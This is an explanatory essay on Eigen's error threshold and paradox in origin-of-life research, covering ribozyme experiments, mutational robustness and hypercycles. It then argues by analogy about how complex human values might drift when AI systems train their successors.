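# Eigen's Paradox and the Faithful Transmission of Complex Human Values

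## What are Eigen's bound and Eigen's paradox?

Eigen's paradox is a problem in the theory of how life began. In 1971, the German biophysical chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how much genetic information natural selection can preserve. Molecules that copy themselves inaccurately have to stay short, but the machinery for accurate copying needs a long set of instructions, so it is hard to see how accurate copying ever started. A similar problem may arise when AI systems build other AI systems. Human values seem to contain a lot of information. If one system trains the next, and so on, each step could alter those values slightly, and a system might already need a rich grasp of the values to catch the changes. No published work appears to develop this comparison in full, so the steps from genes to values are argued rather than established. The biology is better established,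 and much of the argument depends on its details.

### Replicators, errors and bits

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* traces the idea to Richard Dawkins and later David Hull, and notes that a replicator's success usually depends on how quickly and accurately it reproduces, how many copies it makes, and how long it and its copies last. DNA is the standard example. Many theories of the earliest life start instead with RNA, a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit (nucleotides), because RNA can both store information and act as an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a particular reaction.

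The copying error rate, u, is the chance that one unit of the molecule's information changes each time the molecule is copied. The selective advantage, σ, is how many times faster the intact version multiplies than its altered copies. If σ is 10, the intact version leaves ten copies in the time an altered version leaves one.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of four nucleotides takes two bits, so Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, counted 2n bits for a sequence of n nucleotides. That figure is the sequence's capacity. The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of anything is the size in bits of the shortest description that specifies it exactly. A strand of one nucleotide repeated 230 times has a capacity of 460 bits, but its description length is far lower because a few words can describe it.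 A sequence's description length can never be much more than its capacity, because the sequence can always be written out in full. A limit on length therefore also limits the description length of whatever the sequence holds, which is why a result about molecules can bear on information in general.

Eigen warned that the number of bits in a sequence reveals little about what the sequence does, and that information theory always requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as information and what counts as nonsense. In evolution, in his account, selection determines this instead, and a sequence has value if it out-reproduces its rivals under current conditions.

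### Deriving the bound

Take a population of RNA strands, each L nucleotides long. One sequence, the master sequence, reproduces σ times as fast as every altered version of it. Each nucleotide has a chance u of coming out wrong, whatever happens to its neighbours, and so a chance 1 − u of coming out right. The chance that all L of them come out right is

Q = (1 − u)^L.

For every copy that an altered strand makes, a master strand makes σ copies, and only σQ of these are master sequences themselves. The rest join the altered strands. If σQ is greater than 1, the master sequence gains on its mutants whenever it becomes rare, so it persists. If σQ is less than 1, it loses ground in every round, however fast it reproduces. The condition for survival is therefore σQ > 1, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

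ln σ + L ln(1 − u) > 0.

When u is small, ln(1 − u) is very nearly −u, and the condition becomes

L < ln σ / u.

Eigen's bound is the greatest sequence length that selection can maintain at a given error rate. For a sequence of fixed length, the same relation gives the error threshold, the error rate above which selection cannot maintain that sequence.

For example, if u is 0.01 (one error in a hundred) and σ is 10, L has to stay below about 230 nucleotides, or 460 bits, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30. (Without the approximation, the limit is 229.) A strand of 100 nucleotides is copied without error 37 percent of the time, so σQ is about 3.7, well above 1. A strand of 300 nucleotides is copied without error only 5 percent of the time, so σQ is about 0.5, below 1.

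The master sequence may be uncommon even where it survives. Eigen also calculated its share of the population once competition has settled. If we ignore the decay of strands and the rare errors that restore the original, this share is (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). With the same illustrative numbers, it is about 30 percent for a strand of 100 nucleotides and 4 percent for one of 200, and it reaches zero at the bound. Selection therefore maintains a cloud of related sequences around the master, which biologists call a quasispecies.

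Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024) derive the same inequality more simply in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*. They suppose that each organism leaves σ offspring and then disappears, and that a single copying error kills the offspring. Each generation's population is then σ(1 − u)^L times the previous one, so it grows only if that factor exceeds 1. They simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with u = 0.01 and σ = 2, which puts the limit at about 69 units. The population with 69 units died out only after very many generations, as expected with a factor of 0.9997, which shrinks the population by about 0.03 percent a generation.

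In the model with lethal errors, the population dies out. In Eigen's model, the altered strands keep reproducing and the population can be as large as ever, but the sequence that selection had favoured is lost. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) puts "extinction" in quotation marks because the equations track only the proportions of different sequences. Eigen's model is the better model for a line of AI systems, which could keep working capably after the original values had vanished.

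The bound depends far more on accuracy than on selective advantage. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, raises the limit tenfold, from 230 to 2,300 nucleotides, while raising the selective advantage tenfold, from 10 to 100, only doubles it. Reaching 2,300 nucleotides through advantage alone would require a σ of ten billion. Advantage matters most when it is slight: a master sequence that replicates only 5 percent faster than its mutants could sustain about five nucleotides at an error rate of 1 percent. Eigen drew the same lesson from the logarithm and concluded that accuracy in recognising single units has to improve as a species carries more information.

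Eigen did not think perfect copying would be best, however, because a molecule that never made an error would never produce a better version of itself. The ideal for further evolution is a copying accuracy just high enough to preserve what selection has gained so far. This does not settle whether some errors in transmitting human values would also be desirable.

The formula also assumes a very simple relationship between sequence and fitness. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* lists the assumptions: all strands have the same length, the master sequence has high fitness, every mutant has the same low fitness, and no mutant turns back into the master. Mathematicians call this a single-peak landscape. For a sequence of 100 units on such a landscape, *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* gives a threshold error rate of about 2.3 percent,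 which corresponds to a σ of about 10 and is very close to the sharp transition in its numerical results. But it notes that the formula holds only for the single peak, and that on other landscapes the greatest length need not be inversely proportional to the error rate. For instance, much longer sequences can survive if many changes do no harm.

### The paradox as an inequality

Before any copying enzyme existed, RNA could copy itself only through unaided chemistry, with some error rate u₀. Let M be the length of the shortest sequence that codes for a machine able to copy more accurately. Such a sequence might turn up by chance, but for selection to keep it, unaided copying has to sustain it:

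M < ln σ / u₀.

The paradox is that this inequality appears to fail. Accurate copying needs machinery, but the code for that machinery is too long to survive inaccurate copying. *RNA World Modeling* cites an estimate by the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith that copying without enzymes, at an accuracy of up to 99 percent per nucleotide, could sustain about 100 nucleotides. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* arrives at the same figure and calls an error rate of 1 percent "already quite an optimistic assumption". (The worked example gave 230 nucleotides; a limit of 100 corresponds to a σ of a little under 3.) Living cells use three nucleotides to specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so 100 nucleotides would code for a protein of 33 amino acids. It is hard to see how such a small protein could copy RNA accurately. *The cosmological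 model of eternal inflation* points out that even RNA viruses, which make about one error per thousand nucleotides, need a complex protein enzyme to reach that accuracy.

Once the machine exists, M must also be less than ln σ / u₁, where u₁ is the machine's own error rate, or copying errors will destroy the machine's instructions. A sequence could therefore be short enough to arise under unaided copying but too long for the machine it encodes to maintain.

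### Real enzymes and real genomes

Since 1971, chemists have made copying enzymes out of RNA alone. These enzymes, called ribozymes, remove the need to code for a protein. *RNA-catalyzed RNA polymerization* (2001) described one that could extend a strand by up to 14 nucleotides, following a template of any sequence. Copying ribozymes of this family are about 150 to 300 nucleotides long, and none has synthesised either its own sequence or the complementary strand that would serve as its template. The best recorded accuracy for the branch of the family that builds RNA from three-nucleotide pieces is 97.4 percent per nucleotide. At a σ of 10, an error rate of 2.6 percent would sustain only about 87 nucleotides, so these molecules would be too long for their own accuracy even if their origin were explained.

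Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller ribozyme in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. They searched about 12 trillion random sequences and, after 18 rounds of selection and some trimming, arrived at QT45, a copying enzyme of just 45 nucleotides. QT45 can make its complementary strand and, in a separate reaction, a copy of itself. Both reactions are slow, with yields of around 0.2 percent after 72 days, and the self-copying reaction required one ready-made piece six nucleotides long. QT45 is well under Maynard Smith's limit of about 100 nucleotides, so at least for RNA the first inequality no longer looks impossible to satisfy.

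QT45 still fails the second one. Its measured error rate per nucleotide was 7.4 percent when it copied a different ribozyme and 5.9 percent when it made its own complementary strand. At a σ of 10, the bound would allow a 45-nucleotide sequence an error rate of about 5 percent. A σ of 100 would raise that to nearly 10 percent, so the choice of σ matters. Gianni and colleagues avoided guessing σ by measuring how well thousands of QT45's mutants worked and feeding the results into a population model. In the model, active variants made up less than 0.5 percent of the population at the measured error rates, and about 12 percent at an error rate of 2.6 percent, which a larger ribozyme has reached. Most of the mutations they tested harmed the enzyme, so the single-peak picture fits reasonably well here.

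The same experiment allows a rough check on the assumption that errors occur independently. If they did, an accuracy of 94.1 percent per nucleotide would leave about 6.5 percent of the 45-nucleotide strands free of errors, but sequencing found that 10.9 percent were error-free. Errors seem to cluster on the same copies, which leaves more copies without errors than the formula predicts.

Viruses test the bound at much greater lengths. Most families of RNA virus have genomes below 15,000 nucleotides, a limit that *Recovery of proofreading-impaired SARS-CoV-2 reveals a mutator phenotype* attributes to copying enzymes that cannot proofread. Coronaviruses, whose genomes can exceed 30,000 nucleotides, have an additional enzyme that removes wrongly inserted nucleotides. *Genome sizes of animal RNA viruses reflect phylogenetic constraints* notes that the smallest virus in the same order, at 12,704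 nucleotides, lacks that enzyme. The bound would predict this pattern. According to *Deep mining of the Sequence Read Archive reveals major genetic innovations*, the largest known RNA virus genome, at 41,100 nucleotides, also comes from a virus in this order.

| Sequence | Length in nucleotides | Highest error rate under the bound if σ = 10 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| QT45 ribozyme | 45 | 5% |
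| Older copying ribozymes | 150–300 | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| RNA virus without proofreading | 15,000 | 0.015% |
| Coronavirus | 30,000 | 0.008% |
| Largest known RNA virus | 41,100 | 0.006% |

The fit is loose, though. With one error per thousand nucleotides, a genome of 15,000 could persist under the simple formula only if σ were more than three million. Either the viruses at the top of that range copy themselves more accurately than the round figure implies, or many of their errors do no damage. Petrone, Grove and colleagues (2024), in *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism*, also report an outright exception, a virus outside the coronavirus order whose genome of about 40,000 nucleotides carries no recognisable proofreading enzyme. It may have one that nobody has identified, or it may cope with errors in some other way. In either case, the bound is more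 useful as an order-of-magnitude guide to genome length than as an exact limit.

### How the paradox took shape

Eigen began his 1971 article by asking which came first, proteins or nucleic acids (the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA). He called this a modern version of the chicken-and-egg question, and he thought that asking it in this form led to absurdity. Proteins need information to specify them before they can function in an organised way, but that information has meaning only through the functions it specifies. He compared this to a closed loop, whose starting point no longer matters once the ends have joined.

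He was also answering the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had calculated that the appearance of a self-reproducing unit would be "a miracle". Eigen replied that Wigner had assumed random interactions between the molecules. If the molecules carry instructions, and selection acts on those instructions, the calculation no longer applies. But this answer depended on the amount of instruction that selection could preserve, and the bound in the same article showed that this amount is small without accurate copying.

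In the same year, Eigen proposed a solution called the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps the next to reproduce. He developed it further with the chemist Peter Schuster. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, describe the circular problem the two were trying to solve. Better copying requires proteins, proteins require longer sequences, and longer sequences suffer more errors and so require better copying. The problem looked harder when Eigen and Schuster were writing, because the only known enzymes were proteins. After scientists discovered ribozymes in 1982, a single RNA molecule could in principle both carry the genetic information and act as the enzyme that copies it. The paradox then became a question about how long a copying ribozyme has to be, which QT45 partly answers.

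The problem is now called Eigen's paradox, and *RNA World Modeling* gives its usual short form: "no enzymes without a large genome and no large genome without enzymes".

### Successors, handovers and values

When the paradox is applied to AI, a successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system designs, trains or helps to train. The earlier system can help by writing examples from which the new system learns, grading its answers during training, or choosing between candidate versions. A copy of the same file on another computer is not a successor, because the system has not changed. A handover is one step at which values pass from a system to its successor.

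Here, an AI system's values are the standards that determine which of the available actions and outcomes it favours. This definition is based on what the system does across all the situations it might meet. A developer's list of the principles the system should follow is at best evidence of its values, since a system can recite a principle correctly and still act against it.

In these terms, the biological quantities have rough counterparts. Length corresponds to the description length of the values, the copying error rate to the chance that one unit of them changes at a handover, and the copying machine to whatever checks that the successor's values are still the intended ones. Selective advantage is harder to match, because an intact RNA sequence survives by multiplying faster than its damaged copies, while nothing guarantees that an AI system with intact values will have more successors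 than one whose values have drifted.

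## How did life get past the paradox?

Life did begin, so at least one of the assumptions behind the paradox must have been false on the early Earth. Eigen's bound assumes that every copying error does damage, that a single molecule carries all the information, and that damaged molecules keep competing with the intact one. The paradox adds the assumption that an accurate copier must be long. Biologists have questioned each of these assumptions.

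### Changes that do no harm

An RNA enzyme works because the strand folds into a particular shape. It holds that shape by pairing nucleotides in one part of the strand with nucleotides in another, and a different pair will often hold it just as well. Suppose that a share λ of all single changes is harmless. Each nucleotide then has a chance (1 − λ)u of spoiling the copy, instead of u, and the bound becomes

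L < ln σ / ((1 − λ)u).

With σ = 10, u = 0.01 and an illustrative λ of 0.8, the limit rises from 230 nucleotides to about 1,150. Selection maintains the molecule's function while its exact sequence drifts.

Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005), in *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold*, estimated λ from two natural ribozymes that other laboratories had mutated extensively. Activity had been measured for 183 mutants of the VS ribozyme, which has 144 nucleotides, and 142 mutants of the hairpin ribozyme, which has 50. They used these measurements to build a procedure that predicts the activity of any sequence of the right length. It checks whether the strand can still fold correctly, how many of its pairs are mismatched, and what changes have occurred at sites where only certain nucleotides work. By this measure, 26 percent of single changes to the VS ribozyme and 22 percent of those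 to the hairpin ribozyme were neutral. Both figures are far below 0.8, and neutrality at this level would by itself raise the bound by only about a third.

The total effect was larger. In simulated populations of 10,000 molecules, the VS ribozyme survived error rates of up to 5.3 percent and the hairpin ribozyme up to 14.4 percent. When Kun and colleagues replaced the realistic landscape with Eigen's single peak, the limits fell to 1.4 and 4.2 percent. Most of the difference comes from selective advantage. In the realistic landscape the effects of damage multiply, so a strand with several faults barely works and competes poorly. They calculated σ values of 318 and 386 from the simulated thresholds.

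With those values, a copying accuracy of 99.9 percent would sustain a genome of 7,000 to 8,000 nucleotides. That is enough for more than 100 genes of 70 nucleotides each, about as many as a simple RNA-based organism might need. An accuracy of 97 percent, typical of the best copying ribozyme of the time, would sustain only about 250 nucleotides. Both figures depend heavily on σ. If σ were 10 and the share of neutral changes stayed the same, the limit at 99.9 percent would be only about 3,000. The team also extrapolated from two ribozymes that cut RNA to ribozymes that copy it, which they admitted was a leap.

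Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011), in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin*, found a much smaller benefit from neutral changes. In their calculation, a neutral share of 27 percent raised the limit from 998 units to about 1,017, whereas the formula above would give nearly 1,370. The formula assumes that a harmless change stays harmless whatever else has changed. But in their main models, the master sequence has many harmless neighbours, and those neighbours have fewer of their own, so harmless changes soon run out. They accept that the gain is larger if a whole stretch of the sequence is free to vary, but argue that mutants classed as neutral are usually a little less fit than the original, and that these small losses add up. The 2005 estimate is open to this objection because it counted base-pair changes as having no effect if they left activity between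 70 and 130 percent of normal.

*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* tested the formula by solving Eigen's equations for every possible sequence of up to 16 units in a two-letter alphabet. A strand counted as functional if it folded into the right shape. The share of harmless single changes predicted the error threshold well, though less well for longer sequences, and the formula tends to overestimate the error rate a sequence can tolerate. The study also applied the formula to 305 real ribozymes and aptamers (RNA strands that bind a particular target) and found that copying at 99 percent accuracy would sustain all of them. This result is probably optimistic, because the study used the high σ from 2005 and ignored the sites where the exact nucleotide matters.

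Tolerance of errors can also evolve. When the study simulated 5,000 generations of selection for the right shape alone, some of the molecules became more tolerant than 95 percent of random sequences of the same length. Neutral changes therefore do ease the paradox, though probably by much less than the fivefold gain in the illustrative example. Even so, sustaining 305 molecules one at a time falls far short of sustaining a genome.

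### Sharing the information among several molecules

Ten molecules of 200 nucleotides would each fit under a limit of 230, and together hold 2,000 nucleotides of information. But if they copy themselves independently in the same pool, they compete for the same raw materials, and the fastest eventually displaces the other nine. The hypercycle of Eigen and Schuster prevents this by arranging the molecules in a ring, where each depends on the one before it to grow. A molecule that multiplies faster than the rest soon runs short of help from its slower predecessor, so their numbers rise and fall together.

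Small cooperative networks work in the laboratory. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* describes an experiment in which RNA fragments helped one another assemble into self-replicating ribozymes, and three-member networks grew strongly. But cooperation alone does not guarantee more information. Saakian and colleagues point out that the two cooperating molecules in one proposed system had almost identical sequences, so the pair held hardly more information than a single molecule would.

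A more serious weakness is that helping the next molecule brings no direct benefit to the helper. Suppose a copying error produces a version of the third molecule that still receives help from the second but gives none to the fourth. Selection does not remove this version, and favours it if it is copied faster. Biologists call such a molecule a parasite. Every inaccurate copier produces parasites, because a working copying enzyme can still use a broken one as a template.

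*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation on a grid. Each site holds a copying ribozyme, its complementary strand, a useless strand or nothing. A ribozyme can copy only its immediate neighbours, so related strands stay close together and working copiers mostly copy other working copiers. In Higgs's example, the ribozymes survived as long as the chance of a harmful mutation per copied strand stayed below about 14 percent. When the simulation moved all the strands to random sites at every step, the ribozymes died out unless copying was perfect.

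A 14 percent limit on the chance of a harmful mutation is much stricter than Eigen's condition, which would allow a 90 percent chance when σ = 10. At an error rate of 1 percent per nucleotide, the 14 percent limit leaves room for only about 15 nucleotides where an error would matter. The exact limit depends on how fast the strands in the model replicate and decay, but parasites can clearly make the error problem worse.

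Enclosing small groups of strands in fatty bubbles (vesicles) gives better protection. Vesicles with more working copiers and fewer parasites grow and divide faster, so selection between vesicles counteracts the success of parasites inside them. Higgs reports that model ribozymes tolerate more errors in vesicles than on surfaces, and that vesicles also keep several kinds of ribozyme together better. Experimenters have watched copiers and parasites compete inside droplets of water in oil, but the copying enzyme was a protein, which a ready-made translation system produced from an RNA gene. Nobody has yet done the same with a copier made of RNA.

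Compartments deal with parasites better than they deal with copying errors. A dividing vesicle has to pass on at least one working copy of every essential gene, so the total amount of information it can carry still depends on how accurately its genes are copied. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* also notes that protocells, the simple forerunners of cells, can hold a fair number of different genes only if the error rate is low enough.

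### Damaged copies that cannot compete

Many real mutations stop reproduction altogether, instead of only slowing it as in Eigen's model. Saakian and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to work out how this changes the bound. If a share d of single changes is lethal, the surviving mutants also lose some of their offspring to lethal changes, so these losses no longer put the master sequence at a disadvantage. Only errors that create living rivals count against it, and the bound becomes

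L < ln σ / ((1 − d)u).

This has the same form as the formula for neutral changes. In the worked examples, a limit of 1,000 units rises to 1,666 if 40 percent of single changes are lethal, to 5,000 if 80 percent are, and to 10,000 if 90 percent are.

The master sequence, however, becomes extremely rare. With σ = 10, a sequence at the 10,000-unit limit would produce a perfect copy about once in ten billion attempts, and only an enormous population would contain one at all. Saakian and colleagues therefore added truncated selection, in which any strand with more than a few changes from the master has no offspring, and required the master to make up a minimum share of the population. If strands with more than two, three or four changes cannot reproduce, and 80 percent of single changes are lethal, the limit is between 7,050 and 7,900 units. That matches the genome Kun and colleagues had in mind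 for an RNA-based organism, and it is the basis for the claim in the paper's title.

The assumptions are demanding. According to the paper itself, lethal changes are about twice as common as neutral ones in experiments. If about a quarter of changes are neutral, the lethal share is closer to half than to 80 percent. With a lethal share of 40 percent, the limit is between 4,650 and 6,500 units, even with truncated selection. The starting figure of 1,000 units is also high, since with σ = 10 it already requires an error rate as low as about 0.23 percent.

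Evidence for a sharp cut-off is mixed. Kun and colleagues found that harmful mutations in their two ribozymes acted roughly independently, which implies that function declines steadily as mutations accumulate. In QT45, the 45-nucleotide copying ribozyme, Gianni and colleagues found that two mutations together usually did more harm than their separate effects would predict. Truncated selection requires this kind of interaction, but the tendency in QT45 is much weaker than a rule that five mutations always destroy function.

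The argument also assumes that each molecule copies itself. In a mixture where ribozymes copy one another, a strand can lose its function and still get copied, as Higgs's parasites do. Losing that function would be lethal if the strand were enclosed in a compartment that depended on it. But Saakian and colleagues say that their solution fails for dividing protocells. Their calculation relies on the parent molecule surviving each round of copying, whereas a protocell disappears when it divides into two daughters. If too many daughters carry lethal errors, the population dies out. The proposed mechanism may have eased an early stage of molecular copying, but it does not explain how the first cells kept their genomes.

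### Improving one step at a time

The first copying machine only had to be short enough to survive unaided copying and accurate enough to improve on it. For example, if unaided copying has an error rate of 0.01 and σ = 10, the limit is about 230 units. A machine that needs 200 units just fits, although intact strands make up only about 4 percent of the population. If the machine cuts the error rate to 0.001, the limit rises to about 2,300 units and the intact share of the original 200-unit strand rises to about 80 percent. Selection can then maintain a longer machine, which may copy more accurately and raise the limit again.

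Suppose the simplest useful machine needs 300 units. Selection could easily maintain it at an error rate of 0.001, but only the machine itself could bring the error rate down that far. The machine is lost to copying errors before it can do so, and the stepwise improvement in copying never starts.

Errors also constrain later steps, because a longer machine has more places for them and must outperform its shorter rival by enough to make up for the extra damaged copies. *Quasispecies Made Simple* estimates the advantage needed for two kinds of ribozyme that join RNA strands, one with about 70 essential nucleotides and the other with about 40. If the longer kind were 10 percent fitter, it would lose to the shorter kind at error rates above roughly 0.3 percent. A 50 percent advantage would raise that threshold to 1 percent, and a tenfold advantage to 6 percent. At the error rates of early copying,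 small improvements that required much extra length would therefore have disappeared. The copier also has to benefit from its own accuracy, which it will not do if it spends its time copying unrelated strands. This is another reason clustering or compartments matter.

In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) showed in the laboratory how much one such step can matter. They started with a copying ribozyme called 52-2 and put its descendants through 18 more rounds of selection. Each descendant had to build a working copy of the ligase ribozyme from which the whole family descends. A few mistakes would ruin the ligase, so the test favoured accuracy. The selected ribozyme, 71-89, differed from 52-2 by ten mutations.

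The team then had both ribozymes copy the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA. It has about 34 nucleotides, 12 of them strictly conserved. In each of eight rounds, the copier made the complementary strand and then a new hammerhead from it, and only hammerheads that could still cut went on to the next round. Over the full cycle, 52-2 was 81.4 percent accurate per nucleotide and 71-89 was 89.1 percent accurate.

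Because of that difference, more than half of the strands that 52-2 had copied contained at least five mutations by the third round, and their cutting activity was barely detectable by the eighth. The strands copied by 71-89 still averaged fewer than five mutations at the end, and they kept their function. Some improved, because mutations that made them easier to copy more than offset a small loss of cutting activity. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If only the 12 conserved nucleotides matter, a hammerhead would need a σ of about 12 to survive copying by 52-2, but only about 4 to survive copying by 71-89.

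The experiment supports the principle of the staircase but doesn't reproduce it, because neither copier had to copy itself, the experimenters chose which copiers to improve, and protein enzymes multiplied the surviving hammerheads between rounds. Papastavrou and colleagues conclude that RNA copiers must be even more accurate before they can sustain the evolution of molecules as complex as themselves.

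The structure of these ribozymes also fits a history of gradual additions, in this case under artificial selection. In *Structure of an RNA polymerase ribozyme replication complex*, Strutzenberg, Horning and colleagues (2026) found that the old ligase core had survived almost unchanged. Later rounds of evolution had shaped the parts around it into modules that hold the template and the incoming nucleotide in position.

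### How short and how accurate can a first copier be?

The accuracy of a copying ribozyme depends on what it copies and under what conditions. In 2001, the ribozyme in *RNA-catalyzed RNA polymerization* placed 1,088 of 1,100 nucleotides correctly, an accuracy of nearly 99 percent, but each strand had grown by only 11 nucleotides. Accuracy was lower in later work on longer and more difficult templates. Chemistry World's *Self-replicating RNA may lack the fidelity needed to originate life* described a ribozyme with an error rate of about 8 percent, which rose to 17 percent when it copied the ancestral ligase.

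| Copying ribozyme | Sequence copied | Accuracy per nucleotide | Longest sequence under the bound if σ = 10 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52-2 | Ancestral ligase | 84.1% | 13 |
| 5TU | Hammerhead | 89.5% | 21 |
| 71-89 | Complement of hammerhead | 90.9% | 24 |
| QT45 | Hammerhead | 92.6% | 30 |
| QT45 | Its own complement | 94.1% | 38 |
| t5⁺¹, a close relative of 5TU | Average in earlier tests | 97.4% | 87 |

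QT45 is by far the shortest copier in the table, and its accuracy compares well with that of much larger ribozymes. But Gianni and colleagues found that mutations did far more damage to QT45 than to 5TU, which is more than five times as long, probably because nearly every nucleotide in the core of such a small enzyme has a function. A short copier therefore has fewer places where errors can occur, but a smaller share of those errors are neutral.

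Applying the relaxed error threshold to QT45 is risky for the same reason. With a σ of about 350, as in the 2005 study, Eigen's formula predicts that perfect copies would make up about 6 percent of the population at QT45's better accuracy. In the model built from QT45's actual mutants, all active variants together, including perfect copies, made up less than 0.5 percent.

Something also had to copy the first ribozyme before it could copy itself. In enzyme-free copying, a short starter strand grows along a template as loose nucleotides attach to it. Burger and Gerland note in *Toward stable replication of genomic information in pools of RNA molecules* that experiments have added at most 12 nucleotides this way, with frequent errors. A wrong nucleotide slows the next addition, so the strands that reach full length contain fewer errors than average. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately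 Replicating Ribozymes* says this kind of delay eases the error threshold by perhaps a third. But the delay also leaves many strands unfinished.

One way around the 12-nucleotide limit is to spread a circular genome over many short, overlapping strands. Each strand needs to grow by only one or two nucleotides before it separates, pairs with a different partner and grows again. But if the same short run of nucleotides occurs at two places in the genome, a strand from one place can pair at the other and continue with the wrong sequence. This scrambles the information even if every nucleotide pairs correctly. In simulations that Higgs describes, patterns of 12 to 20 nucleotides copied stably, but a 44-nucleotide pattern that encoded a hammerhead barely survived under the most favourable assumptions. Burger and Gerland found that most of the scrambling occurs when two long strands join together.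 Making long strands rarer reduces the scrambling but also lowers the yield. A chemistry in which strands can grow only by single nucleotides reduces it too.

QT45 is 45 nucleotides long, right at the limit of what this scheme could copy. Other copiers of similar size may well exist. Gianni and colleagues estimate that only about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold into a ribozyme of QT45's type, yet they found QT45's ancestor and two unrelated copiers in a search of about 10¹³ sequences. That would be very unlikely unless short copiers are fairly common.

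The paradox is therefore much weaker than it was in 1971, but calling it solved would be premature. Higgs rates the case for copying ribozymes as "Very Strong" and says that they already do what the theory requires. That rating seems too generous when QT45 still cannot maintain its own sequence in a model based on its own mutants. He is more cautious about enzyme-free copying, where nobody has yet clearly demonstrated sustained replication over several generations. The first step now looks achievable, but no experiment has yet taken a sequence from enzyme-free copying to a ribozyme that sustains itself.

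## How much information do human values hold, and how much can be lost?

Whether an RNA sequence survives copying depends partly on its length and on how many of its possible mutations are harmful. Biologists can measure both by counting nucleotides and testing mutants. Nobody has a comparable sequence for human values, and guesses about how much information they hold differ by many orders of magnitude, largely because people are measuring different things.

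### The case for a long description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that no short description could capture what people value. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) states the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity and extends it to idealised preferences, meaning what people would want after examining their own thinking and resolving its conflicts. On this view, clearer thinking would not make a short description possible.

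Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the fullest statement of the thesis, adds the condition that programmers must finish an AI system's goals and then leave it to act without looking at humans again. It claims that those goals would have to contain a large amount of data, and that any goal simple enough to write in a few lines would lead to bad results. This goes further than the claim that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, which would be less worrying if good goals were easy to specify.

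Arbital supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure. Some of these look like means to others. For example, freedom usually makes people happier, so a weak system whose only goal was happiness might give people a little more freedom. But a powerful system with the same goal would look for the most effective method, which might be to build a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no freedom. If that outcome seems terrible, a description of human values has to include freedom separately from happiness.

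Factual reasoning is different, according to Arbital, because it has a simple core. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet the same abilities later let them work out how planets move. This was possible because a few general rules about evidence apply to all these problems. If values have no such core, a system that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail on a fourth.

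Another argument, from counting, puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a single simple principle behind all human values, though it doesn't show that no such principle exists. Arbital notes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes. (The true share is about one in 10²⁴, because ten bytes are 80 bits.) A simple principle would therefore be very unlikely if values were like a string picked at random. But they were not picked at random, and a short law can generate data that looks irregular, such as a long table of planetary positions. Arbital accepts that there is no general proof against such a principle, and relies partly on the poor record of past attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

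The thesis also leaves room for some short instructions, because Yudkowsky rules out only simple solutions that are not "meta". A meta solution, in his sense, refers the system back to people, for example by telling it to learn their values from examples and ask about unclear cases. MIRI calls one version indirect normativity, in which the system works out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. Such an instruction might be short, because most of the information stays in the people it refers to. The long description becomes necessary when a system can no longer consult them, or no longer does.

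### From the genome to a bookcase

Arbital's 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness is only an illustration, and neither Arbital nor MIRI estimates the real length. Estimates of an upper limit usually start from the human genome. With enough computing power, someone could use the genome, some basic biochemistry, the genomes of a few crops and some facts about the climate to simulate whole human societies, then study them to work out what the inhabitants valued. Apart from the instructions for running the study, everything needed to recover the values would be in the starting data, which come to roughly ten gigabytes. Gwern's *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* puts the human genome itself at only one to three gigabytes, depending on the storage format. Much of the genome probably has no bearing on what people value, so the limit could be ten or a hundred times too high.

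The weak point is the step from what people inherit to what they come to value. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 forum post, made this objection in terms of machine learning, where a reward function is the rule that scores a learner's behaviour during training. A short reward function can still produce a learner with complicated values, because the learner also absorbs information from its training data. For example, "do what the people around you praise" is a short rule, but the values it produces depend on who is doing the praising. Similarly, a genome might build a fairly simple reward system in the brain, and a childhood in a particular society would supply the rest of the information.

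The simulation partly answers this objection, since the simulated children would have simulated parents, whose influence also follows from the starting data. But the simulated society might not resemble any real one. The genome was much the same in the Stone Age, when people presumably disagreed with modern people about many things. The genome therefore limits how long a description of some human society's values needs to be. Describing the values of people now alive takes further information about their history, or access to the people themselves.

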